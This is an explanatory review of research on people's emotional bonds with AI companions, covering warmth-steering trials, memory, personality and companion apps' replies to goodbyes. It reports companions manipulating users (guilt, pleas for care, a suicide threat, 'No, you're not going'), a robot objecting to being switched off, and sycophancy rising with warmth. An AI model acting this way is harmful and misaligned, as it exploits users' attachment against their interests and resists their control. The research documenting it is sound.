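Psychologists use the term mind perception for seeing something as able to think or feel. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) asked 46 people recruited at fairs, shops and other public places to rate AI's mental capacities on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants gave AI an average of 4.24 for capacities such as planning and remembering, but only 2.31 for the capacity to feel.

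Each participant then read about Jackie, a companion in the Replika app, and chatted with it for 15 minutes. Half read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and half read that it was a program with neither. The first group saw more potential for feeling in step with Jackie and bonded to it. The effect was medium-sized, and the group's average rating was still below the middle of the scale. The description did not reliably change whether participants thought Jackie could inspire or improve them. People who already believed that AI can feel also saw more potential for a bond.

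This result tentatively supports the idea that people feel closer to a machine when they believe it has a mind that can feel. It is also relevant to the reminders, required by some laws, that a chatbot is not human. But each group had only 23 people, and checks did not clearly confirm that the descriptions had changed what they believed about Jackie.

Warm replies can also change these beliefs. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, told participants they would be talking to an AI, then varied how warm and how competent it was. Participants rated the warmest version 1.3 points more humanlike than the coldest on a seven-point scale, whereas competence made no reliable difference. Warmth also made them feel closer to the AI. A user who starts with a low opinion of the machine's mind may therefore revise that opinion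 because of how the machine writes.

### A listener that does not judge

People may find it easier to confide in a chatbot if they doubt that it has feelings or opinions, since a listener without opinions cannot think badly of them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, asked 1,951 people in three studies to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI.

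Participants who chose the AI expected it to be much less judgemental than a person (*d* = 1.17) and almost as supportive. Those who chose a person expected both to be equally non-judgemental, but thought a person would be far more supportive (*d* = 1.40). Expected support was the best predictor of people's choices, closely followed by expected freedom from judgement. Fear of judgement may thus draw people to AI mainly when they also expect decent support from it.

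However, people do not always prefer AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants chose a human reply in 57% to 62% of trials, even though they rated replies higher when they chose AI. Shi and colleagues suggest that their own results differed because their participants expected a conversation, in which a person has more chance to judge them, while Wenger's received a single message. The choice also depends on who the human is. When Shi and colleagues asked another group about discussing personal issues with "a human", without specifying a stranger, 82% said they would choose a human and 25% said they would choose AI.

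It is less clear whether people reveal more to an AI. Cao's interviewees said they did, but Kleinert's students disclosed at the same rate whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI, and wrote less when they believed it was an AI. Neither Kleinert nor Warren-Smith focused on subjects people find shameful, where fear of judgement should matter most.

The fear of being judged may also be exaggerated. After five minutes with a human stranger, Shi's participants rated the stranger as much less judgemental than they had expected (*d* = 1.02). People who always confide in an AI would not find out whether their own expectations were too harsh.

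### When people get the listener they did not choose

In two of their studies, Shi and colleagues assigned listeners at random, regardless of the participants' choices. Participants knew whether their listener was a person or an AI before the five-minute text conversation began. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI listeners had the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic.

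Participants who had chosen AI rated it above the human listener on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and wish to continue. Those who had chosen a person rated the two about equally, except that they were somewhat more satisfied with the AI. A language model scored the AI's replies as no less empathic for people who had wanted a human, so the difference seems to lie in how people received the replies. But participants made the choice themselves, so those who chose AI may have differed in other ways, such as how much they already liked the technology.

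Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The gap appeared whether people had first chosen an AI or a human. Shi and colleagues describe this as path dependence, meaning that talking to one kind of listener makes people more willing to choose that kind again.

Most of the change in preference seems to have come from the human conversations. Judging by group sizes, about 68% of those who talked to the AI had chosen AI at the start, so their overall preference barely changed. Among those who talked to a person, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. People who had wanted a human but got the AI did become more willing to choose AI. However, the experiment is at least as good evidence that talking to a human stranger makes people more willing to choose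 a human.

### Preferences after a month

Shi and colleagues found a clearer shift towards AI in a 28-day study of 981 people, using data from a larger trial by OpenAI and MIT. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and separately whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

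| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of daily ChatGPT use made no real difference to preferences when the topics were non-personal, so familiarity with ChatGPT cannot explain the shift. Shi and colleagues say that preferences changed only when conversations turned personal. The results for participants who could talk about anything complicate this claim a little. Only about 10% of their conversations were for emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, but their preference for AI rose almost as much. Their interest in human listeners fell less than the personal group's, and the change was not reliably different from the non-personal group's.

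The groups were also unequal at the start, though Shi and colleagues adjusted for this. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis after dropouts and exclusions. Participants reported whom they would choose, which may differ from whom they actually turn to.

Of the ChatGPT behaviours that Shi and colleagues measured, validation of the user's feelings best predicted choosing AI at the end. Users whose conversations contained one standard deviation more validation had about twice the odds of choosing AI. This fits the idea that validation builds closeness, but users who brought more problems to ChatGPT probably received more validation, and may have been moving towards AI anyway.

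### A more precise claim

People can feel closer to a machine that does not understand them, even if they do not think that it is human or that it cares about them. But Kleinert's students at least believed that their partner was answering them at that moment, and the experiment did not test whether they would have felt as close if they had known that the answers were months old. The safest claim is therefore that closeness can grow without actual understanding when people take the words as a reply to them.

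How close people come to feel depends partly on what they believe they are talking to. Labeling the replies as AI usually reduces closeness modestly, mostly by making people doubt that the other party shares their feelings or cares about them. A prior preference for AI increases closeness, and expecting not to be judged makes people more likely to start the conversation.

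## How the amount of warmth and repeated use affect the bond

One conversation can make someone feel closer to a chatbot, but it can't show whether more warmth always brings more closeness, or how that closeness changes over weeks of use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In two randomised trials with 3,534 UK adults, they varied how strongly a chatbot showed relationship-seeking behaviour, much as a drug trial varies the dose.

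### Adjusting warmth inside the model

The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024 and lets anyone download and alter. Such a model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers called activations.

A steering vector is another list of numbers, of the same length, that shifts the activations in a direction associated with some trait. Kirk and colleagues added theirs at layer 31:

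*h′* = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* stands for a token's activations, *v* for the steering vector and λ (lambda) for the chosen strength. The later layers continue from *h′* instead of *h*. A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, 1 adds one copy of the vector, and −1 subtracts one. The trials used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

To find *v*, the researchers had three language models write several thousand situations, such as a user asking for facts or seeking comfort, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. A training procedure then calculated how much *v* changed the log-probability of each reply, and adjusted *v* so that adding it favoured the relationship-seeking reply and subtracting it favoured the other.

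At positive strengths, the chatbot was warm and showed the full range of relationship-seeking behaviour, from jokes to claims of lived experience, while at negative strengths it was cold and formal. These features all changed together, so the trials can't separate the effect of a kind question from that of an invented childhood memory.

### Why a prompt is less steady

A simpler method is to give the model a prompt such as "be friendly". Kirk and colleagues compared their vector with prompts that asked two other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for equivalent levels of relationship-seeking. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 10. Each one-unit increase in strength raised the steered model's score by 2.39 points, compared with 1.83 for Claude and 0.78 for GPT-4o.

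Users can also override a model's instructions by asking for a different style. The researchers simulated people who did this partway through a conversation, for example by saying "talk to me like we're close friends". The prompted models' scores moved by about four points, while the steered model's moved by less than a quarter of a point. They ran this check only at strengths of −1.5 and 1.5, so the milder versions used in the trials may have been easier to shift. The unsteered model shifted as easily as the prompted ones. Partly for this reason, the main analysis compares the two warm versions with the two cool ones and leaves out the version at strength 0.

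The vector had few side effects on ability. In a preliminary study, 297 people judged that relationship-seeking rose linearly with the vector's strength, while the replies stayed coherent. Scores on most of 12 standard tests remained within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. The exception was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The warm versions were therefore probably more agreeable as well as friendlier, and some of their effects may come from the agreeableness.

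### Four weeks or one session

The main trial began with 2,028 adults, recruited online to match the UK population in age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, between April and June 2025, and 1,820 reached the final session. The researchers randomly assigned three things:

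- **Strength.** About 400 people had each of the five versions.
- **Topic.** Half chose from a list of emotional and personal subjects, such as health, work and relationships. The other half debated UK policy with a chatbot that argued in favour of each proposal.
- **Memory.** Half had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. For the other half, every conversation started afresh.

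In a second trial, 1,506 other people from the same pool had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The researchers randomised people within each trial but not between trials, so comparisons between one session and a month of use provide weaker evidence than comparisons between warm and cool versions.

The trial paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week. This kept people in the trial, so their attendance doesn't show how often they would have opened the chatbot without being paid.

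The table shows how much higher, on scales from 0 to 100, people with the warm versions scored than people with the cool ones.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cool |
|---|---|
| Chatbot is engaging | +7.40 |
| Chatbot is likeable | +5.44 |
| Chatbot is helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
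| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 |
| AI really is conscious | +4.93 |

### Enjoyment faded while sadness grew

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cool ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing used to the cool versions. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful.

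Sadness, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" as a measure of separation distress. The average rating rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and each extra unit of strength added another 0.61, though this second effect only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

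Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether. They may have formed a bond that became apparent once separation was real. They may also have been sorry to see a paid daily routine end, which would explain why sadness rose even with the coldest version. But everyone had the same routine, so its ending can't explain the gap between the warm and cool versions. Still, mild regret at the end of the week is a weak proxy for the distress Ainsworth had in mind.

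People's feeling of being understood declined by 1.70 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. On a simple reading of Reis and Shaver's model, feeling understood draws people closer. This fits the difference between versions, since people felt much better understood by the warm versions overall than by the cool ones. But it does not explain why people became sadder to leave the chatbot even as they felt less understood by it.

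### The topic mattered more for reliance

Warmth had only a small effect on reliance, a measure that combined wishing to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and using its information or advice. The conversation topic had about three times as large an effect. People who talked about emotional subjects scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth. They were also more comfortable with self-disclosure, and that gap more than doubled, from 4.15 to 9.26 points.

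Averaged over the month, they rated the chatbot 4.34 points less helpful than the policy group did, and their ratings fell over time. Shi's analysis of ChatGPT users also found that people moved towards AI as a confidant when they used it for personal matters. In both studies, changing only the chatbot's tone would have left a large part of the effect in place.

### Saying goodbye

Ratings can reflect what people think they ought to feel, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could finish at once or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot, giving up some of their own time. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% stayed. Those who stayed had averaged 65.6 on separation distress, against 35.9 for those who left, so the choice seems to reflect the same feeling as the ratings.

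Some of these goodbyes were surely politeness, since people often thank machines too. The odds of staying to say goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that about 28% stayed after one session. The amount of warmth made a difference only in the month-long trial. Goodbyes there were most common with the moderately warm version, but they were also fairly common with the coldest one, so the warm and cool groups did not differ reliably overall.

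Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Evidently, people can want a proper ending even from a chatbot that is not built to give one.

### Friend, tool or mind

On average, participants continued to see the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but warmth moved their ratings 14.48 points towards "friend", which was among the largest effects in the trial. This shift had appeared by the end of the first week and then held steady.

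A month with a warm version also made people more likely to say that AI in general seems conscious and, to a smaller extent, that it really is conscious and can feel emotions, pleasure and pain. Most still did not believe this. A single session had no reliable effect on the belief that AI really is conscious.

Banks and Li found tentative evidence that people bond more readily with a chatbot when they think it can feel. If warm replies also encourage that belief, the two effects could reinforce each other. However, Kirk and colleagues measured these beliefs only at the end of their study, so they can't show that beliefs changed before the bond did.

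### Why moderate warmth had the largest effect

More warmth did not always produce a stronger bond. Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth strength (λ) of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers fitted curves with linear, squared and cubed terms in λ. A positive linear term with negative higher terms produces a curve that rises, flattens and then falls.

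Because only five strengths were tested, the peak could lie somewhat below or above 0.5. That number has no meaning outside this model and vector, so nobody can apply it to another chatbot.

The preliminary study makes it unlikely that the warmest replies were simply garbled. Kirk and colleagues suggest instead that people recoil when a machine shows too much emotion or claims experiences it can't have had. They compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel with robots that look almost human. The warmth may also have come too soon, since people who have just met usually open up gradually, and a chatbot that acts like a close friend in the first week may seem pushy. The trials did not test either explanation. A more capable model than Llama-3.1-70B might also be more convincing at high levels of warmth, which would move the peak upwards.

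The shape of the curve matters more to a designer than the exact position of its peak, because toning down an effusive chatbot halfway to weaken users' bonds with it could strengthen those bonds instead.

### Why memory did little

Memory had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their mental health, although recalling an earlier worry is one of the clearest attunement cues. It slightly increased how much they saw the chatbot as a friend (by 2.98 points) and how conscious it seemed to them (by 4.53), but most of its other effects were close to zero.

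Participants noticed whether their chatbot had memory. When asked whether it seemed to remember their conversations, those with memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those without. But even people whose chatbot had no memory rated the warm versions 13.2 points more personalised than the cool ones. Kirk and colleagues think that warmth may create an illusion of personal attention, so that real memory adds less.

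The AI also had little to remember in this trial. Each participant talked to it for only 100 to 200 minutes in total, over twenty conversations of five to ten minutes, and picked subjects from a list instead of following one problem through. A companion app has far more to recall about someone who has told it about their life for two years. The result is good evidence that memory adds little in the first month of short conversations, but we can't infer much from it about longer relationships.

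### Wanting without liking

Kirk and colleagues interpret the fall in enjoyment and the rise in sadness using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure of an experience, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave each cigarette as strongly as ever and hardly enjoy it.

To see whether this happened in individuals, the researchers estimated each participant's trend in liking from daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and their trend in wanting from the weekly ratings of sadness. They then sorted participants into four groups by the direction of the two trends.

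| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | Aligned engagement: 45.2% | Satiation: 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | Dependency formation: 23.0% | Aligned disengagement: 18.1% |

"Dependency formation" is a stronger label than the measurements support. It would apply to someone whose enjoyment fell slightly while their sadness on Fridays rose slightly, although the researchers also ran checks that accounted for the size of the trends. They did not measure whether participants had lost control over their use or let it crowd out other things, as emotional dependence requires.

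Sadness rose in about 68% of participants, and liking fell in about 41%. If the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both. Only 23% did, so liking and wanting tended to move together even in this trial. The more informative result is that this combination was more common with warm versions than with cool ones.

In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the AI Security Institute, calls the combination of less enjoyment and more seeking "addiction-like". Kirk and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a higher dose of drugs or gambling usually deepens dependence, whereas the strongest warmth put people off, and that severe dependence involves continuing despite harm. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots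 and chatbots that also did not establish a distinct behavioural addiction.

### One extra case in 23 people

The number needed to harm is how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference between the two groups' risks. For the dependency profile, Kirk and colleagues report a number needed to harm of 23 for warm versions compared with cool ones, and an odds ratio of 1.28. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The two figures agree if about 21% of people with the cool versions had the profile:

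1. A risk of 21% corresponds to odds of 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or 0.266.
2. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340 for the warm versions.
3. Converted back, that is a risk of 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or about 25.4%.
4. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

If only 2% of the comparison group had the profile, the same odds ratio would mean about one extra case for every 180 people.

Emotional topics, compared with political ones, also had a number needed to harm of 23. The number was 11 when people who had both a warm version and emotional topics were compared with those who had neither, with an odds ratio of 1.70. These figures imply a risk of roughly 27% for people with both and 18% for people with neither. This comparison is the closest to how people use companion apps.

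The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an increase. For warmth alone, the *p*-value was 0.025, equivalent to about 0.05 in a conventional two-sided test, which is right at the usual threshold. By a rough calculation, the data fit anything from almost no extra cases to about one in every 12 people. The combined result is much firmer, with a *p*-value of 0.002. In every case, "harm" means belonging to the profile, which may or may not lead to anything worse.

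Kirk and colleagues also ran 104 tests of whether particular groups reacted more strongly than others to features such as warmth or emotional topics. No difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They conclude that vulnerable people are more susceptible to AI in general but not especially sensitive to any one feature. If so, lowering warmth would help at-risk users about as much as anyone else. But such tests need very large samples, and they could have missed a moderate difference.

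### Mood and mental health

Warm versions made people feel better immediately after a conversation, when their mood was 2.53 points higher than that of people with cool versions. This benefit shrank over the month.

The chatbot's warmth made little or no difference to users' mental health on average. Two scores combined the results of standard questionnaires, one for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and one for social health (loneliness and social connection). After four weeks, the difference between the warm and cool versions was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health. The confidence intervals rule out an average effect, good or bad, of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so this comparison can't show whether using one is better than not using one. Other trials have examined that question.

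After a month, people who discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the emotional group was no worse off than people who had only a single session, while the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that emotional conversations took up time that could have gone to something more beneficial. This interpretation depends on comparing the month-long trial with the single-session trial, and people were not randomly assigned between the two. If the trials' participants differed in a way the researchers did not adjust for, emotional conversations could have done slight harm or slight good.

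### How training could select for warmth

Developers usually refine language models by having people compare or rate replies, typically within a single conversation, and then training the models to produce more of the kind people preferred. In the trial, the warm versions led in engagement by 11 points in the first session, nearly three times their lead by the twentieth. Training on first impressions would therefore reward warmth more than users' later opinions justify, even though warmth did not make the chatbot more helpful.

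Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues had already argued in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that people were moving from one-off exchanges with AI to sustained social engagement. Methods built around single exchanges are poorly suited to that kind of use. But longer tests would only partly solve the problem. The warm versions were still 4 points ahead after four weeks, so ratings from the last day would also have favoured them. If both trends had continued linearly, the lead would have disappeared about two weeks later, but the trial ended too soon to tell.

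To see whether commercial models had become warmer, the researchers gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on the ten-point scale (confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median model from 2025 behaved like Llama steered at a strength of 0.28, about halfway between the unsteered version and the version that produced the strongest bonds.

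Preference training is a plausible cause of this trend, but Kirk and colleagues did not train any models to test it. Developers also choose personalities deliberately, and some let users pick between a friendly tone and a professional one. A company could choose any level of warmth, whereas training on users' ratings should raise warmth only until people begin to find it excessive. In this trial, people reached that point at about the same level of warmth that produced the greatest sadness at parting and the strongest wish for more AI companionship.

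## Memory, personality and expressed need in companion products

Kirk and colleagues varied how warmly a chatbot wrote. Companies that sell companion apps can also give a chatbot a name, a voice and a personality, let it recall what the user told it last month, and have it write as if it misses the user. Any of these features could deepen a bond more than a single warm reply does, but researchers have tested only a few of them separately.

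### What teenagers describe on Reddit

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) offer a useful way to sort the features in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They studied Reddit posts in which teenagers seemed to be describing relationships with chatbots, including those on Character.AI and Replika. They started with 895,600 public posts from 260 communities and used keywords to find those about attachment, distress or overuse. They then used a language model to identify writers who were probably aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as mentions of exams or parents.

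The model also extracted passages, and the researchers discarded any that did not match the original post word for word. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors. Software grouped the quotations by similarity, and two of the researchers read, merged and labelled the groups, which produced 53 topics.

Nobody verified the writers' ages. In a check on 1,000 posts, the model was right about roughly 95% of the posts it classed as teenage, but it missed about a quarter of those it should have found. The search also favoured posts about dependence and distress, so the study can't show how common these problems are among teenagers. Namvarpour and colleagues published paraphrases of the posts to protect the writers.

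Namvarpour and colleagues propose that a chatbot seems to reciprocate when it meets three conditions. Its replies fit what the user has just said, it carries over earlier conversations so that there is a shared past, and it has enough character, with apparent feelings and preferences, to seem like someone. A companion app can meet all three, whereas a character in a novel can seem like someone but cannot answer a reader, and ELIZA could answer but normally built up no long-term history with a user. They present this as a way to analyse such relationships and do not claim that apparent reciprocity alone causes attachment.

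### Constant availability

A chatbot answers within seconds at any hour. That could support two of the markers of attachment, because the user can easily stay close to it and turn to it when distressed.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which draws on young adults' accounts of romantic relationships with AI companions, reports that constant support was a key reason they stayed. One woman said she no longer had to deal with "the anxiety of waiting for a reply", and others were relieved not to burden their friends. Teenagers in the Reddit posts valued getting support without waiting for an appointment or asking permission. One described a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable.

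These accounts come from people who already relied on a companion, and neither study compared a chatbot that was always available with one available only at certain times. Availability need not lead to dependence, since a secure base helps people explore away from it. On that reasoning, a companion that is sometimes missing or abruptly different might make users cling more than a reliable one would.

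### Memory of a shared past

A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations. To give it a memory, an app stores notes or old messages, selects those that seem relevant to the user's latest message, and adds them to the model's input. Guo, He and Quan (2026) explain in *Before Bringing It Up* that some systems also let notes fade with time or keep them longer if they seem important.

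A companion that recalls an earlier worry can make a user feel understood and cared for. Over months, a shared history could also make the companion hard to replace. One Reddit user thought a character could be recreated on another service but would not feel like the same companion. We would expect this from attachment to a particular figure rather than dependence on a service.

Guo and colleagues interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One liked it when a companion asked whether a batch of jasmine had dried yet, because the question resumed something they had been doing together. Another said it felt as though the character "really experienced those stories with me".

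Accurate recall could also be unwelcome. One companion interrupted a happy karaoke session to ask if the user was okay, because the user had been low two days earlier. Another warned a user against cold drinks just after the user asked for something iced. Guo and colleagues responded by writing instructions that make a model decide whether to ignore a memory, use it silently, mention it or ask first. Two language models acting as judges preferred the resulting replies overall, but no users have rated them.

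The evidence that memory strengthens bonds is mixed. Memory had little effect in Kirk's month-long trial. *Beyond Human Bonds* (Dogruel et al., 2026), an interview study of 12 Replika users, found that memory faults did not much hinder their relationships. Yet some of the Reddit users worked hard to preserve a shared past, repeatedly reminding characters of forgotten details and copying old conversations into new accounts. Memory may do little to start a bond but matter more once the user has a history to lose. Or well-timed recall may strengthen bonds and badly timed recall weaken them, leaving little effect on average. None of these studies tested either explanation.

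### Personality, voice and self-disclosure

Some apps offer ready-made characters, and others let users write their own. The app gives the model a description of the character so that the character's manner stays roughly the same across conversations. This gives the user a particular individual to bond with. Small details can matter to users. After one chatbot changed, a Reddit user wanted its familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back.

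*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) provides some statistical evidence on apparent subjectivity. It surveyed users repeatedly and tested a model in which seeing agency in a companion leads to a feeling of social contact, then engagement, and finally attachment. The model fitted the data at all five measurements. However, it assumes the order of the steps, and people who are already attached may be more inclined to see agency.

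The same study found that people's views of their own companion strongly predicted how they saw a generic chatbot not designed for companionship. Some of the apparent effect of a product's personality may therefore come from the users themselves.

Of these features, voice has the weakest evidence. Namvarpour and colleagues list it among the features that make a chatbot seem like someone. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, report that some companions send unrequested audio messages that users must pay to hear. One came with the text "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time". Companies evidently expect voice to feel intimate, but neither work compared spoken replies with the same words in writing.

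The evidence for self-disclosure is stronger. People tend to share something personal when someone else does, so a chatbot that reveals something personal can start the cycle of disclosure and response that Reis and Shaver described. Guo and colleagues summarise a three-week study by Lee and colleagues, in which a chatbot's disclosures led users to disclose more deeply and affected how much intimacy and enjoyment they reported. Similarly, Kleinert found that students felt closer to partners who revealed more.

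Companies also build more elaborate forms of disclosure into their products. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) mentions Nika AI, an app whose companions write a journal entry about their feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges.

### When a companion seems to need the user

A companion can also write as if it were lonely, hurt or afraid of losing the user. Such messages appeal to the caregiving system by giving the user someone to look after, whereas the other features mostly offer comfort.

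Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Most also shared excerpts from their chats, so the study does not rely only on memory. Companions claimed to need care, coaxed users into talking for longer and begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships in ways that benefit the product to the user's detriment. They recruited some participants by contacting people who had posted publicly about their relationships, which may have favoured dramatic cases.

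People can feel guilty toward a chatbot even when they know it is artificial. One user in the Reddit study knew the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, because doing so seemed to hurt it.

An experiment with a robot gives stronger evidence that apparent need changes behaviour. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, in which researchers randomly assigned people to a Nao, a small humanoid robot, that either objected fearfully or did not object when they tried to turn it off. People left the robot on more often when it objected, and frequently gave compassion as a reason. They had no long relationship with the robot, so a plea can have some effect even without a bond.

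Knox and colleagues use this example in a framework of 18 traits that could make companions harmful. For each of the main traits, they identify possible causes, such as commercial incentives or training data, and possible harms, such as reduced autonomy or worse relationships with other people. They count a user as harmed if the user would have been better off without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one.

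Knox and colleagues' list includes a "propensity to engender protectiveness", as in the robot experiment, and "high attachment anxiety". The second term applies the language of human attachment to a machine's output. It means that a companion may behave like an insecure partner, for instance by sending anxious messages or objecting to the user's friends. Knox and colleagues present the causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

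### The hyper-attachment argument

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, argues that these features are especially powerful together. De Freitas compares AI companions with other things people become attached to. Objects are always available but cannot respond. Celebrities have an inner life but do not respond to individual fans. Pets respond, need care and do not judge, but cannot understand or validate what their owners tell them. Other people can do that, but they are often busy and sometimes critical.

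In his comparison, only AI companions combine reciprocity, apparent empathy, availability, apparent sentience, validation and freedom from judgement with an ability to elicit care. He therefore calls them "hyper attachment objects" and expects them to produce unusually strong attachment.

The comparison shows why companions might be distinctive, but having more of these features does not necessarily produce a stronger bond. Some features may matter far more than others, and some may conflict. Kirk's participants, for example, reacted less favourably to the warmest chatbot than to a moderately warm one. Companions also may not seem sentient to many users, since the people Banks and Li surveyed rated AI's capacity to feel as low.

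De Freitas's second argument concerns what happens when a companion seems distressed. A user who wants to leave then faces two costs, losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help. He calls this "caregiving-system capture" and suggests that it could draw people away from friends and family, because they would be spending their care on the AI. He makes two predictions:

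1. If researchers strengthen people's attachment to a companion, for example through personalisation or repeated conversations, its appeals for care should become better at keeping them in the conversation.
2. Feeling responsible for the AI, or guilty about leaving it, should help explain why companion use replaces time with people. This should hold even after researchers account for how much comfort users seek from the AI.

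Both are predictions, and De Freitas reports no direct test of either. If the second is right, a company could reduce displacement by removing appeals for care while keeping the comforting features.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The most detailed evidence on expressed need concerns the end of a conversation. People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat records. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. A farewell lets the app detect that the user is about to leave and respond.

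De Freitas and colleagues audited how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two people checked each reply for emotional manipulation.

The rates of manipulative replies were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a well-being app, produced none. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. Across all six apps, 374 of 1,200 replies, or about 31%, were manipulative. The abstract gives 43%, which does not match these counts.

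Because the conversations were so short, De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the tactics are part of the apps' default behaviour. The companies did not necessarily write the lines, however. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some may be clingy by design. Knox and colleagues point out that Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend".

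### How much the replies prolonged conversations

De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of such replies by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply, which was either neutral or used one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

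In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, as if it came from a fictional app. They then rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

The table combines the audit with the results of both experiments. The audit column gives each tactic's share of the 374 manipulative replies, some of which used more than one tactic.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share in audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
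|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
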